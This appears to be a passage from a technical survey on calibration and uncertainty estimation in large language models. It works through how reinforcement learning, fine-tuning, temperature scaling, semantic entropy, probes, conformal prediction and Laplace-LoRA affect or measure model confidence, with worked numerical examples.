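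The chat format may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

Reasoning models learn to write out their working through reinforcement learning, usually with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The fall in ECE can be explained by the higher accuracy alone, because the trained model's scores are what it would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50, and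 its ECE and Brier score both equalled its error rate, 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

The base model's stated confidence was already poorly calibrated. This doesn't contradict the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured agreement among sampled answers. Stated confidence is text the model generates, and a model can be calibrated by one measure but not the other.

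Damani and colleagues then added a Brier penalty to the reward:

$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

Here $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. A logarithmic penalty wouldn't work, because it has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

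With the Brier penalty, ECE fell to 0.03 on HotpotQA and accuracy stayed at 62.1%. On the other six datasets, ECE was 0.21, which is less than half the figure for ordinary reinforcement learning but still high. Lee and Lee (2026) likewise report in *RL-ARC* that models trained with recent methods of this kind remain overconfident under distribution shift. They also report that these methods reduce reasoning performance somewhat.

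### Does reinforcement learning also spoil the ranking?

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning also makes a model's confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. An even rise in confidence would leave that ranking unchanged. They studied GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. As training went on, accuracy rose, but AUROC, which measures the quality of the ranking, steadily fell among answers to the same question.

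They trace this to the objective, which amounts to maximizing the average lead of right answers over wrong ones in log-probability per token. Suppose three pairs of right and wrong answers have leads of 5, −1 and −1. Their average is 1, the same as if every lead were 1, but only one pair is ranked correctly instead of all three. The algorithm can therefore raise the average by widening leads on easy questions while hard pairs stay in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues replaced the objective with one in which pairs that already have a large lead have little weight. This improved the ranking by up to 15%, with accuracy similar to GRPO's or better.

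Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's confidence a worse predictor of success before it reasoned, but a better one afterwards. They measured confidence by how sharply the model's token probabilities were concentrated. Before reasoning, the trained model's score was worse than chance at predicting which maths problems it would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.32, against 0.59 for the original model. After reasoning, a majority vote among the most confident 10% of the trained model's attempts was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all attempts. The same filter hardly helped the original model, and it reduced accuracy in versions trained to imitate a stronger model.

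The two results are hard to fully reconcile. Both groups used GRPO, but they started from different models and defined confidence differently. Wang and colleagues also scored every pair of answers, while Li and colleagues examined the effect of keeping the top 10%. Reinforcement learning could worsen the overall ranking and still leave the most confident attempts more reliable than the rest.

### Calibration in newer commercial models

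Overconfidence persists in 2026, but it varies widely between developers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its main group of answers, but only about 82% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

More reasoning doesn't always improve a model's Brier score. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened to 0.121 at high effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than older Google models. Brier scores also improve when a model gets more answers right, so these differences only partly reflect calibration. These figures don't isolate the effect of post-training,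 which would require comparing each product with its base model.

### Overconfidence from a small dataset

Fine-tuning on a few hundred or a few thousand examples can cause overconfidence even with the cross-entropy loss that favours calibration in pretraining. If a model chooses between two options and its choice leads the other by $z$ logits, its confidence in that choice is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$ if the choice is right and $\log(1+e^{z})$ if it is wrong.

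At first, training lowers the loss by correcting wrong answers. With so few examples, the model soon gets them all right, but the loss stays above zero because no finite lead gives 100% confidence. Increasing the lead still lowers the loss, so training keeps enlarging the logits. On new questions, some of the model's answers are wrong, and each wrong answer adds more to the loss as the lead grows. For simplicity, the table assumes that every question has the same lead and that the model gets all the training questions right but only 67% of new ones.

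| Lead in logits | Confidence | Loss on training questions | Loss on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 67% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 2.64 |

Accuracy is the same in every row, so a developer who watches only accuracy will not notice the problem. The derivative argument still holds, but only for the training set, where the model is about 100% confident and 100% right. There is too much pretraining text for the model to memorize, so false confidence still raises the training loss during pretraining.

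Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, found that LLaMA2-7B was overconfident after fine-tuning. On one small common-sense dataset, it was right 67% of the time, but its average confidence was about 99%. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights, but this still left about 6 million parameters to train on datasets of fewer than 10,000 examples. Training was also long. Its 5,000 steps, at four examples each, would go through a dataset of 1,000 examples 20 times.

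### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction for logits that are too large is to divide them all by one number, the temperature $T$, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With logits of 3 and 0, the first option has a probability of 95%. At a temperature of $T = 2$, the logits become 1.5 and 0, and the probability falls to 82%. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. Temperature doesn't change which option has the largest logit, so the chosen answer and the accuracy stay the same.

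To find $T$, a developer runs the trained model on labelled examples held out from training and picks the value that gives the lowest NLL. In the last row of the table, that value is 11.3, which shrinks the lead from 8 to 0.7 and lowers the confidence to 67%. Chatbots use the same formula to make their sampling more or less random, but the user or developer chooses $T$ for the style of the output rather than fitting it to the accuracy of the answers.

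When labelled examples are unavailable, *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence as the reference for calibration. Using the small model Gemma-3-12B as the reference cut GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%.

### What one temperature cannot repair

A single temperature $T$ applies the same correction to every question. If a model is overconfident on one subject and underconfident on another, raising $T$ improves calibration on the first but worsens it on the second. Temperature scaling also can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones that have the same logits. When each question has two options, it doesn't change how questions rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. With more options the ranking can change, but the method does nothing to ensure that it improves.

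Temperature scaling also can't move a confidence across 50% when the only choice is between right and wrong. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which GPT-5-mini judged the emotional dominance expressed in texts. The ECE of its stated confidence was 0.624, and temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.351. The scores suggest that the model was right about 15% of the time and that temperature scaling lowered nearly every confidence to 50%, the lowest it could reach. Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit and also adds a constant, reduced the ECE to 0.005. Even then, the Brier score was 0.130, about the same as if every answer had been given a confidence of 15%, so the corrected confidences did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

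Distribution shift is a more serious problem because the held-out examples don't reveal it. Suppose a model always has logits of 3 and 0 and is right 82% of the time on the data used to fit $T$. The fitted temperature is 2, and calibration on that data is perfect. If the model is then given unfamiliar questions, has the same logits and is right only 60% of the time, its confidence is still 82%. It would need a temperature of 7.4, but finding that value requires labelled examples of the unfamiliar questions.

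Models become less confident on unfamiliar questions, but often not by enough. When Yang and colleagues tested a model on law questions instead of the common-sense questions it was fine-tuned on, its accuracy fell by about 41 percentage points, but its average confidence fell by only about 22. A temperature fitted to the common-sense questions would correct the model's overconfidence on those questions but leave much of the additional overconfidence on law questions.

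Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found the same limit in two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error on familiar data, while label smoothing helped on unfamiliar data. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the right option from 100% to, say, 90%. With two options, the loss is then lowest when the right option's logit is 2.2 higher than the other's, so training no longer widens the gap indefinitely. But the same target applies to easy and hard training examples, and a developer has to set it before fine-tuning begins.

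## Estimating uncertainty from a model's outputs

Temperature scaling and label smoothing work on probabilities over a fixed list of options, and free text has no such list. For free text, developers can compute a confidence score from token probabilities, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, compare several of its answers to the same question, or train a small classifier on the network's internal activations. These methods need different kinds of access to the model, and they miss different errors.

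### Token probability

The cheapest score uses numbers that the model computes anyway. To avoid penalizing long answers, evaluators usually average the log-probability over the answer's $T$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The exponential of this average is a typical probability per token, and the reciprocal of that probability is the perplexity. The model doesn't have to generate extra text to calculate the score, but the calculation requires token probabilities, which some commercial providers don't show users.

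Averaging token probabilities across an answer hides uncertainty about a single word. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) plots the entropy of the next-token distribution as Qwen3.5-9B writes an answer. The entropy is near zero at most steps and rises sharply at a few. If a model gives a probability of 0.3 to a year in a ten-token sentence and 0.99 to each of the other nine tokens, the geometric mean is 0.88. In a 30-token sentence, the mean would be 0.95, although the year is just as uncertain. Some methods reduce this problem by giving more weight to the tokens that answer the question.

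Weighting doesn't help when the model gives a false statement a high probability. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes this failure and two others. A model trained to admit ignorance writes "I don't know" with low entropy, so a refusal can get the same score as a confident correct answer. On questions about citations, wrong answers tend to have lower entropy than correct ones, the reverse of the usual pattern.

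### Stated confidence

Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is, and the reply takes only a few tokens. In a variant called P(True), the evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, once a model has been trained with reinforcement learning, asking it for a confidence number or a ranked list of guesses with probabilities can give better calibration than using token probabilities. But the result depends on the prompt's wording, and prompting alone doesn't reliably remove overconfidence.

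Small models often state almost the same confidence for every answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Larger models vary in calibration. Among the 15 frontier models in *ConfidenceBench*, the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than a calibrated-random baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

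A model's stated confidence can carry information that its token probabilities lack, though this doesn't make it accurate. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports experiments that pushed a model's activations towards high or low confidence at different points in the text. Pushing them just after the answer changed the stated figure markedly, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. Blocking the model's attention to the question and answer as it wrote the figure gave further evidence that it retrieves an estimate stored earlier.

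Studies disagree about which of the two scores is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one comparison in which stated confidence does better, another in which token probability does better on less common questions, and a third in which agreement among samples beats stated confidence. It also shows that the score that appears best can change with the measurement procedure, even when the answers are the same.

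### Agreement and semantic entropy

When a model lacks the information to answer a question, it will often give different answers if asked repeatedly. The simplest way to measure agreement is to group the sampled answers by meaning and calculate the share that fall in the largest group. Nakkiran and colleagues used this measure in their calibration experiments. It works with any chatbot that can vary its answers, but generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

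Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses the sizes of all the groups. A second model first compares the answers in pairs. It puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, the probability of a meaning is its share of the samples, and the score is the entropy of these shares:

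$$p_k = \frac{|C_k|}{K}, \qquad H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of samples, $M$ is the number of meanings and $C_k$ is the group of samples with meaning $k$. Other versions weight each answer by its token probability.

Suppose that ten answers to a question split 6, 3 and 1 over three meanings. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

$$H_{\text{sem}} = 0.6 \times 0.511 + 0.3 \times 1.204 + 0.1 \times 2.303 \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

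A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. With ten samples, semantic entropy ranges from 0, when all the answers have the same meaning, to 2.30, when all ten have different meanings. If the ten answers had split 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the largest group would still hold 60% of them, but the semantic entropy would be 1.23 because the remaining answers would be more scattered.

The method suits arbitrary facts that a model has to guess. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday would score 1.10 nats, the maximum for three samples. But the score can miss a disagreement if the second model groups answers wrongly, for example by treating two different drug doses as equivalent.

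### When every sample is wrong

If all ten samples repeat the same false answer, they form one group with a share of 1, and since $\ln 1 = 0$, the semantic entropy is zero. Ten samples of the correct answer would get the same score. A model that has learned a common myth from its training text can easily repeat it in every sample, and drawing more samples wouldn't reveal the error.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets the answer was wrong in nearly half of the cases where all the samples agreed. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy with five samples per question on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The average entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. Semantic entropy separated the two poorly, with an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers trained on the model's activations.

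Answers also agree more often at a lower sampling temperature. In experiments with Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found more high-certainty hallucinations at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Chance can also produce agreement. If a model gives one meaning a probability of 90%, ten samples will all have that meaning about 35% of the time, and the uncertainty score will then be zero even though other meanings have a 10% probability.

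### Probes on internal activations

As a transformer processes text, each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. A linear probe is a small classifier that converts the hidden state $h$ into a probability of error:

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to examples labelled right or wrong. Running the probe adds almost no computation to generating the answer, but the developer needs the labels and full access to the network.

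Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model wrote them. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the training data using web search. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for both semantic entropy and token entropy. Adding LoRA matrices, which slightly change the model, raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90.

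Even the best probes are too unreliable for many uses. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the correct items, they caught about 70% of the invented ones. If an answer contained 900 correct items and 100 invented ones, they would flag 90 correct items and 70 invented ones, so most of their warnings would be false. Obeso and colleagues also had the model stop and abstain when the probe's score was high, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way eliminated about half of the correct answers. The labels are also imperfect. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged items.

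Researchers disagree about how well probes work on new kinds of questions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that linear probes and more complex detectors performed almost randomly outside the training distribution. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained probes on two question sets and tested them on a third, where they performed poorly overall. But Obeso and colleagues trained a linear probe on about 25,000 answers covering many subjects, and it reached an AUROC of 0.86 on maths problems. More varied training data may explain the difference, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. A developer would need to test a probe on labelled examples from the intended use.

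### How the scores compare

Kang and colleagues compared many of these methods on the same questions. The table gives AUROC for some of them on trivia (TriviaQA), school maths (GSM8K) and claims in long biographies (FactScore-Bio). The token-probability score gives more weight to words that answer the question, and the agreement score compares the meanings of several samples.

| Score | LLaMA-3 8B: trivia | Maths | Biographies | GPT-4o-mini: trivia | Maths | Biographies |
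|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted token probability (MARS) | 0.763 | 0.730 | 0.660 | 0.792 | 0.735 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.698 | 0.836 | 0.652 | 0.717 |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.670 | 0.772 | 0.833 | 0.658 |
| Agreement (Eccentricity) | 0.809 | 0.703 | 0.695 | 0.817 | 0.754 | 0.671 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.813 | 0.735 | 0.681 |
| Classifier trained on token probabilities (LARS) | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.677 | 0.852 | 0.840 | 0.640 |
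| Classifier trained on hidden states (SAPLMA) | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.651 | – | – | – |

The trained classifiers do best on short answers but lose their advantage on biographies, where stated confidence does best and no method exceeds 0.72. However, stated confidence is close to chance on LLaMA-3's maths answers. Both models are old and small by 2026 standards, so the methods may rank differently on current models.

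How well a detector works can depend heavily on the model. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, tested detectors on five question sets with Gemma-4-26B and the much smaller OLMoE. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.584 on Gemma and 0.770 on OLMoE. Semantic energy, which uses raw logits to address cases where the sampled answers agree but are wrong, scored 0.475 on Gemma and 0.866 on OLMoE. Perplexity scored 0.608 on Gemma but only 0.172 on OLMoE, where it usually ranked wrong answers as more trustworthy than right ones. A developer who chose a score because it worked on one model could therefore miss errors on another.

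Good ranking also doesn't ensure good calibration. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B on questions that it answered after writing out its reasoning. On one benchmark, SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against other samples, had an AUROC of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.43. The probability of the whole answer ranked answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.67, but was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.27. Semantic entropy isn't on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer can turn such a score into a probability by fitting a curve to labelled examples, for instance with Platt scaling.

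### Where in the network uncertainty can be read

Probes often beat semantic entropy, but they have the advantage of training on labelled examples, so their better results don't prove that hidden states contain much more information than the answers. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, the classifier trained on token probabilities did slightly better than the one trained on hidden states.

Liang and colleagues separated the two effects by training classifiers on information from four stages of the computation. The stages are the updates that individual network components make to the hidden state, the hidden state those updates add up to, the token probabilities computed from it, and the distribution of meanings across sampled answers. Each stage can discard information, so a score based only on meanings can't recover everything that was in the hidden state.

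The loss was small. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a classifier that used the meanings of 20 sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.884, adding the hidden state to 0.908, and adding the component updates to 0.910. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, adding the hidden state brought a larger gain, from 0.929 to 0.965. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, AUROC ranged only from 0.796 to 0.807. Because each classifier kept the previous one's inputs, these figures don't show that a hidden state alone is better than 20 samples.

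The hidden state helped most with confident errors, which agreement between answers does not reveal. When a small model kept repeating a wrong answer in the arithmetic example, its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. Errors still became harder to detect at every stage as the model's confidence rose.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and this routing may provide further signs of uncertainty. Fonseca and colleagues trained a classifier on the router's choices, disagreement between experts, and more common internal measurements. Its average AUROC was 0.912 on Gemma and 0.882 on OLMoE. No single routing measurement worked well on both models. The method took about three times as long as ordinary generation, but less time than sampling five answers.

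### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a score into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The score doesn't have to be calibrated. *SAFER* (2025) sets out split conformal prediction, the usual version, for a fixed list of options. A developer takes $n$ labelled calibration cases that the model didn't train on and gives each a score

$$s_i = 1 - p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The developer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at rank

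$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold $\hat q$. Here $\alpha$ is the share of cases in which the set may miss the right answer, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question $x$, the answer set contains every option whose score is no higher than the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p(y \mid x) \le \hat q\,\}$$

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th lowest score is 0.82. The set then contains every option with a probability of at least 0.18. If the options for a new question have probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.06, the set contains the first two. If one option has a probability of 0.95, the set contains only that option. Some robot planners ask a person for help when the set contains more than one action.

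The short proof in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025) uses ranks. If there are no ties, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the scores of the 99 calibration cases. The set contains the right answer when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%.

The formula uses $n+1$ because it counts the new case along with the $n$ calibration cases. For a 90% target and ten calibration cases, it selects the tenth score, which gives coverage of 10/11, or 91%. Taking the ninth score because nine is 90% of ten would give only 9/11, or 82%. With fewer than nine cases, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the set must include every option. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) adds that, without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$. Ties can raise coverage further but cannot lower it below the target.

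### What the conformal guarantee covers

According to the theorem in *PASC* (2026), the guarantee holds for any distribution of data and any number of calibration cases, provided that the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely, as with random draws from the same source. A developer who calibrates on common-sense questions and then uses the system for legal ones loses the guarantee. Changes to the model can also invalidate the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines what remains of the guarantee when the settings for running a model change after calibration.

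The guarantee is also an average over cases. If half the questions are easy and the sets cover 98% of their answers, coverage of the hard half can be as low as 82% and the overall figure will still be 90%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee exact coverage for each individual case from a finite sample without further assumptions. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration cases, the threshold's long-run coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

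The guarantee holds even with a poor score, but the sets become less useful. Suppose that in ten of the 99 calibration cases, the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. The 90th lowest score is then above 0.99, so later sets include options to which the model assigns very low probabilities. Confident errors that semantic entropy would miss therefore enlarge the sets, if the calibration cases contain enough of them.

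Coverage doesn't limit the error rate among the answers a system gives. Suppose a system builds sets with 90% coverage for 100 questions and answers only the 60 for which the set contains a single option. All ten permitted misses could fall among those 60, which would make 17% of its answers wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore sets its threshold to control the error rate among the answers given.

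Free text adds another difficulty because the candidates have to come from the model's own samples. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) points out that a finite sample may contain no acceptable answer, in which case the usual conformal score can't always be defined. If this happens on 15% of questions, no way of choosing among the samples can reach 90% coverage. The paper's method guarantees coverage only when the user accepts an error rate above a minimum. A lower error rate would require more samples or a better model.

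## Estimating uncertainty after fine-tuning: the Laplace approximation

Methods based on token probabilities, repeated answers and probes all use a single fixed set of model weights. But after fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, many different sets of weights would fit the training data about equally well, and they may give different answers to a new question. Bayesian methods average predictions over these plausible sets. They have become practical for large language models because developers can fine-tune a model by training only a small number of added weights.

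### Low-rank adaptation

Much of the work in a language model consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large weight matrices, and full fine-tuning changes every entry in those matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each original matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and learning an update that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

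Here $x$ is the input to the layer and $h$ is its output. $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the update. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so at first the model behaves exactly like the original.

The update has $r(d+k)$ trainable weights instead of $dk$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank $r$ of 8, that is 65,536 instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. However, the update can change the output in at most eight independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning rarely needs more, and they found that a rank of one or two was enough on GPT-3, whose matrices have 12,288 rows.

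On GPT-3, LoRA with a rank of 4, applied to two matrices in each attention layer, reduced the file for one task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. It also reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, a developer can add the update to $W_0$, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. The set of LoRA matrices for one task is called an adapter.

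### Averaging over adapters

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the adapter's weights $\Delta = (A, B)$ before training. Bayes' rule combines it with the fine-tuning data $\mathcal{D}$ to give the posterior:

$$P(\Delta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(\mathcal{D} \mid \Delta)\,P(\Delta)$$

Adapters that fit the data well and were plausible to begin with get the most probability. The Bayesian model average then weights each adapter's prediction by its posterior probability. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark for these methods, write it as an integral, which they approximate by averaging over $N$ adapters drawn from the posterior:

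$$P(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int P(y \mid x, W_0, \Delta)\,P(\Delta \mid \mathcal{D})\,d\Delta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(y \mid x, W_0, \Delta_n)$$

If three sampled adapters give an answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, its confidence is their average, 0.83.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large network, so every method approximates the posterior. A thorough description of the posterior would include a covariance matrix, which records how each weight varies with every other. For a model with 7 billion weights, this matrix has $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries and would take about 200 million terabytes at four bytes each. For the 6 million adapter weights that Yang and colleagues trained, it would take 144 terabytes, which is still far too much, but a heavily compressed version fits on a single graphics card.

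Yang and colleagues also argue that a Bayesian treatment is more useful in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because a small fine-tuning dataset leaves the right weights uncertain.

The drawback of this shortcut is that it treats the frozen weights $W_0$ as if they were known exactly. Suppose the base model has learned a medical myth and the fine-tuning data don't mention it. Most plausible adapters may then leave the myth in place, so averaging their predictions would not lower the model's confidence in it.

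### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

Samples from a posterior make it possible to estimate the two terms of the entropy decomposition. If $\bar p$ is the average of the sampled predictions $p_n$, the mutual information, or epistemic part, is the total uncertainty minus the aleatoric part:

$$\hat I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n)$$

The table applies the formula to three sampled adapters and a question with two possible answers. Entropies are in bits.

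| Probability of the first answer | Average | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric part | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average, but in the first the adapters disagree, while in the second each adapter gives the two answers equal probability. Sampling many answers from a single adapter can't distinguish these cases, since an adapter that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 will produce an even split whatever the reason.

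A mutual information of zero doesn't mean the answer is right. The adapters in the third row, for example, could all be making the same mistake. Estimates from small samples are also too low on average. If half the posterior probability belongs to adapters that output 0.9 and half to adapters that output 0.1, the true mutual information is 0.53 bits. Two draws will come from the same half 50% of the time and give an estimate of zero, so the average estimate from two draws is 0.27 bits.

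### Fitting a Gaussian around the trained adapter

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. David MacKay studied it for neural networks in 1992. According to *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022), it later fell out of favour because finding the curvature of larger networks took too much computation. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) describes an estimate of the curvature that needs less computation, which Ritter and colleagues proposed in 2018. Yang and colleagues built on this estimate for their method, Laplace-LoRA.

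The method begins with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, which supplies the best-fit weights $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$. In theory these maximize the posterior under a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$ for every adapter weight. An adapter whose weights are all zero leaves the base model unchanged, so the prior favours staying close to the base model. Weight decay is the usual way to apply such a prior, but Yang and colleagues trained without it and chose $\lambda$ afterwards. Their Gaussian approximation is therefore centred on the weights where training stopped, which may not be the exact peak of the posterior.

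The next step is to measure how sharply the posterior falls away from that point. Near a peak, the logarithm of the posterior is roughly a downward parabola, and the exponential of such a parabola is a Gaussian:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}(\theta_{\text{MAP}}, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

$F$ is the curvature from the data, and $\lambda$ is the curvature from the prior. Suppose $\lambda$ is 4. A weight with a data curvature of 96 has a variance of 1/(96 + 4) = 1/100 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A weight that does not affect the training answers has a data curvature of zero, so it keeps the prior's standard deviation of 0.5.

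The exact curvature is too expensive to compute and can be negative in some directions, which would imply negative variances. Laplace-LoRA therefore uses the Fisher information, which *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) writes as

$$F = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x_n)}\Bigl[\nabla_\theta \log P(y \mid x_n)\;\nabla_\theta \log P(y \mid x_n)^{\top}\Bigr]$$

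where $N$ is now the number of training examples. The expectation runs over the answers that the model itself considers likely.

This formula helps explain why the method lowers the confidence of overfitted adapters. On a question with two options, an example's contribution to $F$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's confidence. This factor is 0.22 when one option leads the other by 0.7 logits, but 0.0003 when it leads by 8. Once training has made the lead that large, the loss is almost flat, so the data hardly constrain the weights and the Gaussian becomes wide.

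The width then depends heavily on $\lambda$. Yang and colleagues choose it by maximizing the model evidence, an estimate of how probable the training answers are when averaged over the prior. If $\lambda$ is too small, the prior is spread over so many weights that those that fit the training data get little probability, and if it is too large, the prior is concentrated on weights that don't fit. Because this calculation uses only training data, Laplace-LoRA doesn't need the held-out examples that temperature scaling requires. Yang and colleagues also tried choosing $\lambda$ by the loss on held-out examples, which loses that advantage.

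### Compressing the curvature

Even for an adapter, $F$ has 6 million rows and columns. Laplace-LoRA first ignores any connection between layers, and counts $A$ and $B$ as separate layers. Within a layer, it approximates the curvature as a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices:

$$F_\ell \approx \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}] \otimes \mathbb{E}[g g^{\top}]$$

up to a factor for the number of examples. Here $a$ is the layer's input and $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to its output. Each weight connects one input to one output. The curvature for a pair of weights is the entry for their two inputs in the first matrix times the entry for their two outputs in the second.

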